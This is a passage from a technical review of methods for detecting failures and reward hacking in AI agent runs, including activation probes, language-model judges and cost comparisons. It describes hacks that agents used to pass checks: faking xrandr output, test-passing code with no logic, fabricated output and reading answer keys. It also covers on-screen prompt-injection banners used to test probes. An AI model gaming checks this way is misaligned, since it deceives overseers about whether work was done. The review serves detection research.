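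The distance detects a deviation spread over many coordinates. Naagarajan and Streif trained eighteen sparse autoencoders on the activations, and on the customer-service runs the best single feature scored 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the full distance. A few-shot head that relied on a handful of features would therefore miss most of the signal.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and the builder sets the threshold so that it flags 10 percent of successes. At that threshold, a combination of activations, text and tool errors finds 63 percent of failures, so it flags about 32 failures and 95 successes, and only a quarter of the flagged runs are failures. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs fail, that share drops to 6 percent. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people review first.

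### Naming the step that went wrong

An expert may want to know where a run failed as well as whether it did. The last-step rule is right 67 to 96 percent of the time on the three sets of Llama agent runs because of how the labels are made.

Naagarajan and Streif look for the decisive step in a failed run by replaying it against a fresh copy of the database. After each step, a program checks whether the correct actions could still produce the intended result. A step is decisive if it makes that result impossible. Cancelling the wrong reservation is a decisive step, but a run in which the agent gives up early usually has none, because someone could still finish the job. Only 66 of the 596 failures in the large set had a decisive step (36 percent of airline failures and 2 percent of retail ones). The rest are labelled by convention at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always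 at the end.

With the positional correction, Naagarajan and Streif report a method's gain over the best content-blind rule, which always names the first, middle or last step, instead of its raw accuracy. A method gets credit only if its gain is positive and statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. Choosing the step with the highest z_t falls short of the best rule by 36, 35 and 85 percentage points on the three Llama sets. Even its 53 percent accuracy on the second set is barely above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Chance is that high because 14 of the 34 failures in that set have only one step.

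When Naagarajan and Streif kept only the 38 failures whose decisive step the replay could verify, the best positional rule was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for random guessing. The last-step rule therefore works because of the convention, not because agents tend to make their decisive mistake at the end.

The convention also made a language-model judge look worse than it was. Mistral-Small-24B agreed with the labels on 41 percent of failures in one airline set and 5 percent in another. A revised prompt that explained the convention raised these figures to 85 and 31 percent, so many of its earlier errors were disagreements about what the label meant. An expert who labels steps should write down what counts as the point of failure. Otherwise, a few-shot head could learn that the labelled step is usually near the end and appear to have learned the expert's judgment.

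Some methods still look good after the correction. On mathematical solutions, where the first error can fall anywhere, two language-model judges beat the positional rules on every set of problems. On one part of Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents, a published system, RAFFLES, is right 52 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for always naming the first step. The choice of rule matters, though, because always naming the second step is right 26 percent of the time on the same part, better than the best result in the paper that introduced the collection.

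### OAT

The distance from trusted runs ignores the order of steps. OAT, the method of Yeh and colleagues that learns to reconstruct successful runs, takes order into account. It treats a run as a continuous path through the activations. The network keeps an internal state z that changes as the path moves,

z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) dX(v),

where u runs from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, X is a smooth curve through the activations of successive steps, and f is a small trained network. From z, a linear map reconstructs the activation at each step, and the steps with the largest errors are the suspects.

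Yeh and colleagues tested OAT on 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require many different tools, after marking the faulty steps by hand. OAT ranked faulty steps above sound ones with an AUROC of 0.629. Its F1 was 0.435, compared with 0.411 for two older anomaly detectors that score each step separately, so modelling the sequence helped only a little.

The lead over language-model judges is larger but less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o (0.212) and GPT-5 (0.181) both scored lower than naming one step at random (0.255). The judges also named few steps, whereas one version of OAT always names three, in runs that average about seven. Yeh and colleagues included the random and first-step rules but not a last-step rule, which might have done well because the final answer is faulty in several runs they describe.

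OAT tends to miss early mistakes that appear only in the agent's reasoning. In one run, the agent wrongly decided at the first step that it had no suitable tool, and ten steps later it reported that it could not reach the file. OAT scored the first step low and the last one high, although an expert would probably learn more from the first.

Part of the difficulty may come from OAT reducing the activations to their 64 leading principal components. In their customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that the difference between failures and successes lay mostly outside the leading components of the trusted runs. The two studies used different models and tasks, but before relying on this reduction, a builder should test whether it discards the signal.

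### Finite-state machines

A log can also be reduced to its sequence of actions. *Automata from Agent Traces* does this, without needing step labels, to build finite-state machines, which are diagrams of which kinds of step follow which. The method replaces each message with a symbol for its type, such as "customer message" or the name of the tool the agent called. The machine has a starting state and one state for each symbol, with a move from one state to another if the second symbol followed the first in the logs. The method drops most moves that occur only once. The airline runs of τ²-bench have 17 symbols, so their machine has 18 states.

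Fit is the share of a run's steps that the machine can follow before it reaches a move it doesn't contain. A single machine built from the runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 1.000 on each model's runs, but it already includes moves learned from all four. Machines built from one model's runs are a stricter test, and they score 0.962 on the other models' runs for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom.

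The structure the machine keeps therefore does not distinguish the models. *Automata from Agent Traces* attributes this to the tools, tasks and instructions the models share. In Johnson and Helm's text embeddings, by contrast, the system's identity was one of the strongest signals. Replacing messages with symbols removes wording and style, which an evaluator should usually ignore.

On τ²-bench, the machines built from successful runs and from failed runs are identical, so their structure doesn't separate the two. Across the paper's datasets, the fit score predicts failure no better than chance. Successful and failed runs do differ in how often they make each move. A classifier that uses these frequencies, along with details such as message length, predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.864 on airline tasks and 0.779 on retail. It was trained on hundreds of runs labelled pass or fail, and the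 random split probably put attempts at the same task in both the training and test sets, so it may partly be recognising hard tasks.

Frequencies also reintroduce some differences between models. Averaged over the three τ²-bench domains, a classifier trained on one model's runs scores 0.877 on that model and 0.786 on the others. This drop suggests that the frequencies are partly specific to each model, though the paper doesn't test whether they identify the model.

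The machine permits both versions of the airline agent's run if the logs contain enough examples of each. The two versions would differ in how often a lookup directly follows a cancellation, and a head could learn this difference from a few labels if no other frequency happened to match the labels. But the symbol for a lookup records only the tool's name, so an agent that checked the wrong reservation would look as careful as one that checked the right one.

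## Reward hacking in terminal logs

An agent can fake the evidence that a check relies on, which goes beyond careless checking such as looking up the wrong reservation. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must set up a virtual display so that a standard program, xrandr, lists three screen resolutions. Some agents passed by replacing xrandr with a script that prints those three resolutions, even though no such display existed.

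Faking a display to earn a reward is reward hacking, which *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) defines as obtaining a reward by subverting the measurement instead of accomplishing the task. A real display would earn the same reward, so an evaluator has to look at how the agent obtained the reward.

### The Terminal Wrench data

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects runs of this kind from five public benchmarks in which agents work through a command line. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with an added instruction to look for ways to pass the check without solving the task as intended. The data cover 331 tasks, or 323 in a later count by Zhong and colleagues. In 3,632 runs the agent earned the reward through a hack, in 1,216 it solved the task properly despite the instruction, and in 1,441 it earned no reward. In 2,352 separate baseline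 runs, the agent solved the task without being given the instruction.

The most common hack, found in 2,243 runs, is writing a program that passes the tests but contains no real logic. Agents also printed made-up output (1,071 runs), read the checking code or answer keys (529) and replaced or altered system programs (428). One run can involve several of these.

A language model decided which runs were hacks. Zhong and colleagues inspected the first 49 tasks where the model had flagged at least one hack and found no false positives, but this doesn't show how many hacks the model missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead plants known shortcuts in the tasks so that software can record their use, but the software can't record any other hack.

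Each hack run comes in three versions. The original includes the instruction to hack. In the sanitized version, a language model reworded the agent's messages to remove explicit references to hacking, while the commands and their output stayed the same. The stripped version leaves out the agent's messages.

### An embedding shaped by three flags

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, a preprint from the company Tamarillo, trained a small encoder (about 14 million parameters) on these runs to turn each one into 128 numbers. Like a few-shot evaluator, their detector is a linear head on a frozen embedding. But they trained the encoder on labels for thousands of runs, then fitted the head to the same runs using one of those labels, so the method is neither self-supervised nor few-shot. It is still useful for testing what remains hard when the encoder has learned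 from the label that the head must predict.

Three yes-or-no labels record whether the agent earned the reward, whether it did so by hacking, and whether it was instructed to hack. After cleaning, the data contain four combinations of these labels.

| Group | Rewarded | Hacked | Instructed to hack | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, sanitized | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2,386 |
| Proper solution despite the instruction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,164 |
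| No reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,212 |
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2,352 |

Training makes the distance between two embeddings match the number of flags on which the runs differ. Every embedding has length one, so two of them can be at most 2 apart. For runs a and b that differ on D of the three flags, the loss is

L = mean[(‖f(a) − f(b)‖ − 2D/3)²],

averaged over all pairs in a batch of 32 runs. A hack run and a baseline run differ on two flags, so their target distance is 1.33. A hack run and a proper solution by an instructed agent differ only on the hack flag, so their target is 0.67.

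No embedding can meet all these targets. The hacks, the unrewarded runs and the baselines should each be 1.33 from the other two groups, and the proper solutions by instructed agents should be 0.67 from all three. A point that is 0.67 from two points 1.33 apart must lie halfway between them, and no point can be halfway between all three pairs. Training can therefore only approximate the targets. It also gives the hack flag no more weight than the instruction flag, although only the hack flag concerns what an expert would judge.

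The encoder still separated the groups well. By the end of training, the average distance was about 0.17 between two hack runs and about 1.06 between a hack run and a clean run. Belenky and colleagues then froze the encoder and fitted a linear probe to the hack flag with logistic regression.

### Traces of the instruction

Every hack in the data followed an instruction to hack, so a classifier could detect the instruction instead of the hack. In the original runs, the instruction is visible in the first two actions. Belenky and colleagues found that a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, reached an AUROC of about 0.97 using only those actions.

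Belenky and colleagues used the sanitized runs for this reason, but the rewording had left traces of the agent's assignment. They used a word search and a language model to flag runs in which the agent still mentioned it, for instance by calling itself an authorised "Red Team" agent. This flagged 1,246 of the 3,632 sanitized runs (34.3 percent), but only two of the instructed runs not labelled as hacks. A rule that looked only for such mentions would therefore catch about a third of the hacks with almost no false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.67. They dropped the flagged hack runs before training.

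The contrast between the two groups may partly reflect how the researchers tuned the language model. They tuned it on the instructed runs without a hack label, assuming that those runs rarely mention the assignment, but did not check this manually. Yet a GPT-5.4 judge gave the same runs a median suspicion of 0.94, against 0.05 for baselines, and the researchers attributed the high score to the adversarial context visible in the agents' reasoning. If mentions remained in these runs but not in the hack runs, the encoder may have learned to associate a mention with the absence of a hack.

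Sanitizing may also have added a clue to which runs were hacks. A language model rewrote the agents' messages in the hack runs but apparently not in the others, so an encoder could recognise hacks partly by the rewriter's style. Rewriting the messages in the other runs with the same model would test this, but Belenky and colleagues don't report doing so.

A builder can also check a detector on hacks that nobody requested. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on runs by a coding agent whose prompt told it to pass the tests by any means necessary. For tasks with read-only tests, the prompt also explicitly allowed hard-coded answers. When they removed this permission from the read-only tasks, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 22 percent to 0.9 percent, or 37 runs out of 4,000. Their detectors still caught 70 to 87 percent of the 37 while flagging at most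 0.4 percent of the honest runs. The estimate is rough because there were so few positives, but it suggests the detectors had learned more than the effect of the prompt. Belenky and colleagues did not test their encoder on unprompted hacks.

### Results with the agent's reasoning visible

On 690 runs of tasks absent from training, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.947. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of clean runs, it caught 83 percent of the hacks.

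The test contains 223 hacks and two kinds of clean run: 219 baselines and 248 runs in which an instructed agent failed or solved the task properly. A probe that detected only the instruction would rank every hack above every baseline but tie on the other 248 runs, for an AUROC of 0.73. When Belenky and colleagues left out those 248 runs, their probe's AUROC rose to 0.965. The probe's AUROCs with and without those runs imply an AUROC of about 0.93 against the 248 alone, so the encoder captured more than the presence of the instruction, although the rewriter's style could account for some of that.

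Belenky and colleagues also ran the GPT-5.4 judge on the 442 hacks and baselines, using the prompt that Bercovich and colleagues had published. The judge reached an AUROC of 0.951, slightly below the probe's 0.965. This small lead is weak evidence that the probe recognises hacks as well as the judge does, because the instruction and the hack always occur together in this smaller set, and the encoder had learned from both flags while the judge had no training on the data. Belenky and colleagues also compare the probe with a score of 0.972, which they attribute to the best individual judge, but Bercovich and colleagues report it as the score of their only judge on hacks committed by GPT-5.4.

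### Results without the reasoning

The agent often explains in its messages what it is about to do and why. To measure how much the encoder depends on these messages, Belenky and colleagues first removed them only at test time, then trained a new encoder on runs without them. The table compares both results with the judge's published scores.

| Detector | Reasoning text | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
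|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Visible | 0.947 | 83% |
| Encoder | Removed at test time | 0.621 | 9% |
| New encoder | Removed in training and testing | 0.763 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 judge | Reworded in hack runs | 0.947 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 judge | Removed from hack runs | 0.917 | 44% |

The drop to 0.621 shows that the first encoder relies heavily on the reasoning. It doesn't measure how much information the actions contain, because that encoder had never been trained on runs without reasoning. The new encoder is a better test of this. In an analysis that compared only runs of the same task, it scored 0.72, the same as its overall score in that analysis, so it wasn't merely recognising tasks on which hacks are common.

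The new encoder was best at detecting hacks in which the agent had searched for the checking script or for hidden answers. The hacks it missed mostly involved listing and reading files, which honest agents do too. In a sample with 167 hacks, it detected 74 and the first encoder detected 143. The first encoder had missed only seven of the 74.

The judge's score of 0.917 suggests that the commands and their output hold much more evidence than the small encoder extracts. Recognising that a program contains no real logic requires understanding its code. The encoder had to learn this from about 5,700 runs, whereas the judge, GPT-5.4, already had extensive knowledge of programming. The encoder also takes in at most 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), while Belenky and colleagues estimate that a typical run is about 10,000 tokens for the judge.

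But the judge and the new encoder were tested on different clean runs. The judge had to separate hacks only from baselines, while the encoder also had to separate them from runs by instructed agents, which is harder. If the encoder's test had the same mix as the 690 runs, scores of 0.917 against baselines and 0.63 against instructed runs would produce its overall AUROC of 0.763. The choice of clean runs could therefore, in principle, explain the whole gap. That seems unlikely, because leaving out the instructed runs raised the first encoder's AUROC by only 0.018, but nobody has reported the new encoder's score against baselines alone.

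The honest runs used as the judge's baseline also seem to have kept their reasoning. Their average suspicion score is 0.1777 in all three of the judge's tests, which would happen if Bercovich and colleagues altered only the hack runs and reused the baseline scores. If so, the judge compared hacks that had no reasoning to honest runs that still had it, and the 0.917 doesn't measure the evidence in the actions alone.

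Jiang and colleagues provide independent evidence that a classifier can detect hacks without the agent's reasoning. They fitted logistic regression to 22 simple features of the final files, such as whether the agent had removed tests and whether its code contained values from the visible tests. The classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.985 among runs of the same problem. They had 133,009 labelled training runs, and the language model that supplied most of the labels could see some of the same comparisons between old and new tests, which probably helped. Hacks in terminal tasks are also more varied, so a fixed list of features would miss many of them.

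Whether the reasoning helps also depends on the judge. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public data sets on reward hacking. Removing the reasoning lowered the AUROC of one language-model judge, Qwen Flash, from 0.977 to 0.950, but raised that of a smaller one, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849. When Gill and colleagues predicted success from text embeddings, including the reasoning did not help in the one condition they tried.

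A detector that relies on an agent's explanations is also vulnerable to changes in how the agent words them, as Belenky and colleagues confirmed for their encoder.

### Failed hacks with a clean label

The hack flag in Terminal Wrench marks only hacks that earned the reward. The 1,212 unrewarded runs in Belenky and colleagues' data probably include some failed hacks, because the agents had been told to look for shortcuts. Belenky and colleagues describe these runs as refusals to hack, while Bercovich and colleagues call them only attempts without a reward. Training treats failed hacks as clean, although an expert would probably object to them just as much as to successful ones.

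Jiang and colleagues trained seven detectors to flag every attempted shortcut and seven to flag only successful exploits, meaning shortcuts that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. They then measured how well each detector ranked all runs with a shortcut above honest runs of the same problem. On test problems where the agent could edit the tests, 2,478 runs contained a shortcut, but only 333 of those were successful exploits. Detectors trained to flag every attempt had AUROCs between 0.946 and 0.998, while those trained to flag only successful exploits had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65. The worst detector usually ranked the shortcuts below the honest runs, probably because most shortcuts had been labelled clean in its training data. The difference was much smaller when the tests were read-only, since more of the shortcuts there succeeded.

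For a few-shot evaluator, the remedy is to ask experts whether the agent attempted a shortcut and to record separately whether it worked. With only a dozen labels, even two or three failed attempts labelled as clean could badly distort the head.

### An attempt to grow a taxonomy

Belenky and colleagues originally hoped to discover the kinds of hack from the data. They planned to train the encoder on the three flags, group the embeddings with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters, and have a language model name each cluster. Membership in each named cluster would then be another flag in the next round of training.

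Three rounds produced four names, including "straightforward-task-completion" and "fabricate-verifier-outputs", and the last round found no new clusters. The adjusted mutual information between the clusters and the hack flag was 0.054, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Clusters with these names should be much more informative about hacking than that, even though clusters could be useful without matching the flag exactly. Belenky and colleagues concluded that the names reflected the naming prompt instead of the data, and went back to the three flags.

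The loss sets the target distance between any two hack runs to zero because their flags are identical, even if one agent faked a program and the other copied an answer. Training therefore discourages the differences between kinds of hack that the clustering was supposed to find. Adding flags also dilutes the original ones. A difference in the hack flag alone produces a distance of 0.67 with three flags, but only 0.29 with seven. If the new flags are wrong, they weaken a label that was mostly right, and the next round of clustering starts from a worse embedding.

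Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, had more success by leaving the interpretation to people. They note that the raw text of actions can cluster by software project instead of by what the agent was trying to do. Their tool therefore uses a language model to summarise each action without the project's details. It then embeds the summaries with a ready-made encoder and highlights actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, such as one model's runs versus other models' runs. A person then decides whether these actions are a problem.

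Hodoscope led to the discovery that agents on Commit0, a coding benchmark, could recover the original code from the project's stored history. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the gap, one model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent. On three data sets, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach the first confirmed hack after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. A version that used HDBSCAN took 4, 20 and 87. A builder could use such a tool to choose which runs the experts should label. However, it would miss a hack that is equally common in every group, and it needs a language model to summarise every action.

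### The cost of judges and probes

Belenky and colleagues estimate that one verdict from a GPT-5.4 judge costs about a cent, and that running their encoder once on a laptop uses about a ten-thousandth of a cent of electricity. At those rates, a million runs would cost $10,000 with the judge and $1 with the encoder. They call the estimate rough and say the judge could cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as the encoder. The comparison uses a commercial price for the judge but only the cost of electricity for the encoder, leaving out the hardware, the training and the thousands of labels, which came from a language-model judge.

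Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same type of hardware. Qwen3-8B took 35.7 milliseconds and 1,140 extra tokens to judge each run, while a linear head on activations the agent had already computed took 3.2 milliseconds and no extra tokens. The head was also more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.785, though it had been trained on the task and the judge had not. The roughly elevenfold saving in time is far smaller than the estimated saving in money because Qwen3-8B is a small model, unlike commercial judges such as GPT-5.4. If an expert needs ten minutes to read a log, labelling 24 runs takes four hours. At a cent per verdict, a judge could score a few thousand runs for less than the expert's time would cost, so a few-shot head saves money mainly when there are many more runs than that to score.

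## When a high probe score reflects format or topic

In the terminal logs, every hack followed an instruction to hack, so a probe could score well by detecting either the hack or the instruction. The same problem arises whenever two things always occur together in the labelled data. It is easy to miss with language models because their activations (hidden states) record so much about a text. A linear probe can often separate two sets of texts perfectly, and its score doesn't show which differences between the sets it used.

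Probes on a language model's activations share part of the few-shot design, because the model is a frozen encoder pretrained largely by self-supervision. But the most detailed studies of these probes typically use hundreds or thousands of labels, and take them from dataset names, automatic tests or other language models instead of experts.

### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Deduction applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. For each kind, they took 250 problems from a separate dataset: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for induction and αNLI for abduction. The model answered 86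 percent of the 750 problems correctly.

At layer 32 of 40, a logistic regression probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy on held-out problems. But each label was the name of a dataset, and the datasets differ in subject, vocabulary and layout. For example, αNLI offers two possible answers and the others offer four. The probe also used the activation at the last word of the prompt, before the model had begun its answer, so at best it could have detected a plan to reason in a certain way.

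The perfect score is suspicious because a probe that detected only the dataset would achieve it. The researchers concede that the labels are imperfect, since some ARC questions probably need more than one kind of reasoning. A probe that detected the reasoning should not match the label on a few of those questions.

Sahoo and colleagues ran four controls. First, they trained a probe to identify the dataset, and it also reached 100 percent accuracy, as it was bound to, because the dataset labels and the reasoning labels are identical. Second, they tried to predict the kind of reasoning from the number of answer options alone and reported an accuracy of 33.3 percent. That figure looks wrong, because labelling every problem with two options "abduction" and every other problem "deduction" gets 500 of the 750 right, or 66.7 percent.

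The third control used only the two datasets with four options, and the probe still separated them almost perfectly. The number of options therefore can't explain the whole result, though subject and vocabulary could.

For the fourth control, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a ridge regression that predicts each activation from the dataset's name, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes' accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, which is chance. They treat this as their main evidence that format explains the separation.

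The drop would have happened whatever the probe had detected. A regression on the dataset's name predicts roughly the average activation for that dataset, so subtracting the prediction leaves residuals that average roughly zero within every dataset. Since each kind of reasoning comes from one dataset, no weighted sum of the residual coordinates differs on average between the kinds, and logistic regression can do no better than set every weight to zero. If the model did prepare three kinds of reasoning, the subtraction would have removed the evidence of that too. The paper partly acknowledges this among its limitations and leaves to future work a milder version that would remove only option count and response length.

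Using several datasets for each kind of reasoning would be a better test. The paper mentions FOLIO as another deductive dataset and AbductionRules as another abductive one. A probe trained on the original datasets and tested on these would have to rely on something that deductive problems share across sources.

### Tests of the model's behaviour

In the first of two further experiments on what the model did, Sahoo and colleagues wrote a short description of each kind of reasoning and compared it with the model's written solutions, using the model's last-layer activations as embeddings. The closest description matched the intended kind for 42.5 percent of solutions, against 33.3 percent for guessing. They conclude that the model reasons in much the same way on all three datasets. But with around 700 solutions, a nine-point gap is about five times the typical chance variation, so the solutions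 differ somewhat. Similarity to a short description is also a crude measure of how a model reasons.

The second experiment used steering, a causal test. The researchers computed the difference between the model's average activations for two kinds of reasoning, then added this difference vector to its activations while it wrote. If the vector controlled how the model reasons, adding it should have more effect than adding a random vector of the same length. Adding the difference vector corrected 40.0 percent of previously wrong answers, while 20 random vectors corrected 31.7 percent on average. Five of the 20 did at least as well as the difference vector, so the p-value is (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286. The test used at most 15 problems, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

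The study shows that a perfect probe score is not evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning when the examples of each kind come from a separate dataset. Its title goes further, but neither the fourth control nor the steering test can establish that the distinction is missing from the activations.

### A banner with scrambled text

A better control changes the content while keeping the surface the same. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* (ICML 2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Someone other than the user may place an instruction on the screen, and developers would like a probe to detect when an agent encounters one. The study replayed recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, with and without a banner containing such an instruction. A linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.998.

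The labels recorded only whether a banner was present, so the probe could predict them without using the banner's text. When the researchers replaced the text with a meaningless scrambled version, the probe separated those screens from clean ones just as well. A direct comparison did not reliably distinguish the real banners from the scrambled ones.

The study also covered instructions placed in text that an agent receives, such as a page's code or a tool's reply. On these examples, a baseline that ignored the input's content and used only four numbers describing it already reached the maximum score. The researchers had made each altered example by modifying a clean one, which detectably changed these numbers.

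The controls do not prove that the probe is blind to content. Suppose the embedding is (0, 0) for a clean screen, (3, 0) for a scrambled banner and (3, 0.1) for a real one, with random noise of 0.1 in the first coordinate. A nearest-class-mean probe fitted to clean screens and real banners gives the coordinates weights of 3 and 0.1. It scores real banners at 9.01 on average and scrambled ones at 9.00, with noise of 0.3, so its AUROC between them is 0.51. The probe does use content, but the effect is far too small to notice.

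In this example, the embedding's second coordinate perfectly separates real banners from scrambled ones, and a head fitted to both could use it to tell them apart. Testing an existing head on look-alikes therefore shows only what that head relies on. To find out what the embedding contains, a builder has to fit a new head with look-alikes in the training data.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), apparently a fuller account of the same experiment, uses these results to set rules for what a paper may claim. Researchers may say that the probe separates clean screens from this type of altered screen in this dataset. They may not say that it detects malicious content if the metadata baseline is at its ceiling, or if the confidence interval for distinguishing real from scrambled banners includes 0.5. They also may not call the probe content-blind without testing it on many harmless instructions.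 The study had only five templates for harmless instructions and recommends at least 20.

### Topic or approach in mathematical solutions

Despite those results, activations may record more than format and topic. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, argue that activations are organised by how the model solves a problem, whereas text is organised by topic. If so, an evaluator judging how an agent worked would do better with activations than with a text encoder.

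One study collected eight models' solutions to 3,800 problems and clustered them by the models' activations, without using labels, separately for each model and each of five datasets. This produced 225 clusters. A cluster counted as topic-pure if more than 70 percent of its problems had the same topic label, such as algebra or geometry. Only 36.9 percent of the activation clusters were topic-pure, compared with 81.8 percent when the same solutions were clustered by the words they contained.

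One dataset, GSM8K, has a single topic label, so all its clusters are topic-pure by definition. Leaving it out lowers the activation figure to 22.0 percent. GSM8K inflates the text figure in the same way, so the contrast between text and activations would remain.

Showing that the activation clusters follow the approach is harder, because nobody had labelled the solutions by approach. Goudarzi and colleagues used two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, to judge the clusters. For each cluster, the judge saw the five solutions nearest the centre and tried to name an approach they shared. A cluster counted as coherent if at least four of the five followed the named approach and the name was more specific than the topic or cut across topics. The judges found 82.2 and 77.3 percent of clusters coherent, compared with 6.2 and 11.2 percent of 80 sets of five solutions drawn at random from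 other clusters in the same dataset.

This comparison favours the real clusters. The five solutions nearest a cluster's centre are alike because of how they were chosen, while the random sets mix several clusters. The judges saw only those five, though a cluster contains 135 solutions on average. They didn't judge the text clusters, so those might have done as well or better. Solutions in a cluster about probability could easily share an approach too.

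Some of the approaches are also very broad. One cluster groups problems from geometry, algebra, number theory and precalculus because every solution turns the conditions into equations, eliminates variables and solves what is left, as a large share of solutions in competition mathematics do.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Goudarzi and colleagues asked each model to solve 50 problems by different methods, such as listing cases or setting up an equation. For 60 to 96 percent of the problems, depending on the model, the solutions fell into at least two clusters. When they only reworded the problems, for seven of the eight models, 70 to 84 percent of the rewordings stayed in the original cluster.

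For Qwen2.5-1.5B, solutions moved with the method in 64 percent of problems, while 72 percent of rewordings stayed. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of problems and the second a share of prompts. With two rewordings per problem, the share of problems in which at least one moved must lie between 28 and 56 percent, and this is the fair comparison for the 64 percent. The gap is smaller than it first appears, but it remains in all seven models even at the upper limit of each model's range.

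However, solutions that use different methods also differ as text. Listing cases usually makes a solution longer than solving an equation does and uses different words, whereas rewording the problem may barely change the solution. Goudarzi and colleagues report no control for solution length and did not repeat this experiment with text clusters, so the clusters may partly reflect length or wording.

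Goudarzi and colleagues also clustered on only three numbers for each component of the network, two measuring the average size of its activations and one multiplying size by a gradient. These numbers discard the pattern across coordinates, which a linear head on raw activations can use. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same size, but a linear head separates them easily. If topic is recorded in such patterns, the clustering would miss it, while a head could still learn it by accident. The study therefore gives a builder little reason to expect that a head on raw activations will ignore topic.

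### Shallow cues for important steps

Training a separate classifier on shallow cues alone is a direct way to test whether a probe relies on them. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, using steps from mathematical solutions written by five reasoning models. They counted a step as important if the model needed it to reach the right answer. To find such steps, they deleted parts of each solution and checked whether the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. They also required the remaining text to be something the model could plausibly write.

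A small neural network trained on activations from all layers distinguished important steps from removable ones with about 80 percent accuracy or more, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the larger dataset, HARP, a linear probe on the same activations was only two to five percentage points less accurate, so most of the distinction was linearly decodable.

The shallow cues included a step's position, its length, how many numbers and arithmetic symbols it contained, how much it repeated earlier steps, and stock phrases such as "let me think" or "double check". None correlated strongly with the probe's predictions. A linear regression on all of them performed better than chance but much worse than the probe. Part of that gap may come from the choice of classifier, since the probe was nonlinear.

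Nikankin and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same type of network for the probe and for their comparisons with text embeddings and word counts, which still did worse. They also trained probes on random labels and on activations from a network with random weights. The first scored 50 percent, and the second scored above chance but below probes trained on the real model's activations. These are the most thorough controls of any study discussed here.

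When the model processed each step without its context, accuracy on HARP fell by 10 to 25 points. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a step's importance depends on the preceding reasoning, which is plausible. But they describe dividing the data by step, which would put steps from the same solution in both the training and test sets. The share of removable steps varies a great deal between solutions. For one model, it averages 38 percent with a standard deviation of 27 points. A probe that recognised the solution could do well by predicting whichever label is more common there, much as the predictor in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' example used only each task's failure rate. A step processed alone gives far less information about which solution it came from, and losing that information could also explain part of the drop. Testing the probe on solutions kept entirely out of the training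 set would settle the question.

### Labels from a language-model judge

Even a probe that passes every control can reproduce errors in its labels. Li and colleagues trained their heads to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores, from 1 to 5, for five qualities such as logic and fluency. If DeepSeek-V3 gives longer solutions higher scores, the heads will too. Testing them on new solutions scored by DeepSeek-V3 won't reveal this bias, because the new scores will also contain it. Detecting it would require a test set labelled by experts.

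This study comes closer to the few-shot setting than the others, but its small tests limit what its results can establish. The number of examples per score depended on how many the rarest score had, which was 17 for fluency on GSM8K. Only 17 of the 85 examples in total were for testing, so one more correct answer would raise the accuracy by about six percentage points.

Li and colleagues also tested whether heads trained on one set of mathematical problems work on another. For Qwen3-1.7B, heads that separate high scores (4 and 5) from low ones had a weighted F1 between 72 and 93 on new solutions from the same dataset. On the other dataset, their weighted F1 fell to between 24 and 63. These ranges don't overlap, so the results are not comparable, although the paper describes them that way.

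If the test data contain equal numbers of each score, 60 percent of the solutions are labelled low. A head that ignores the solution and always answers "low" would then get an F1 of 75 on that class and 0 on the other, for a weighted F1 of 45. Of the ten cross-dataset scores, one is exactly 45.00 and five are lower. The heads might still rank solutions correctly and only need a different cut-off. AUROC would have shown whether they do.

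### A procedure for testing a head

These studies suggest four tests that a builder can run before trusting a head.

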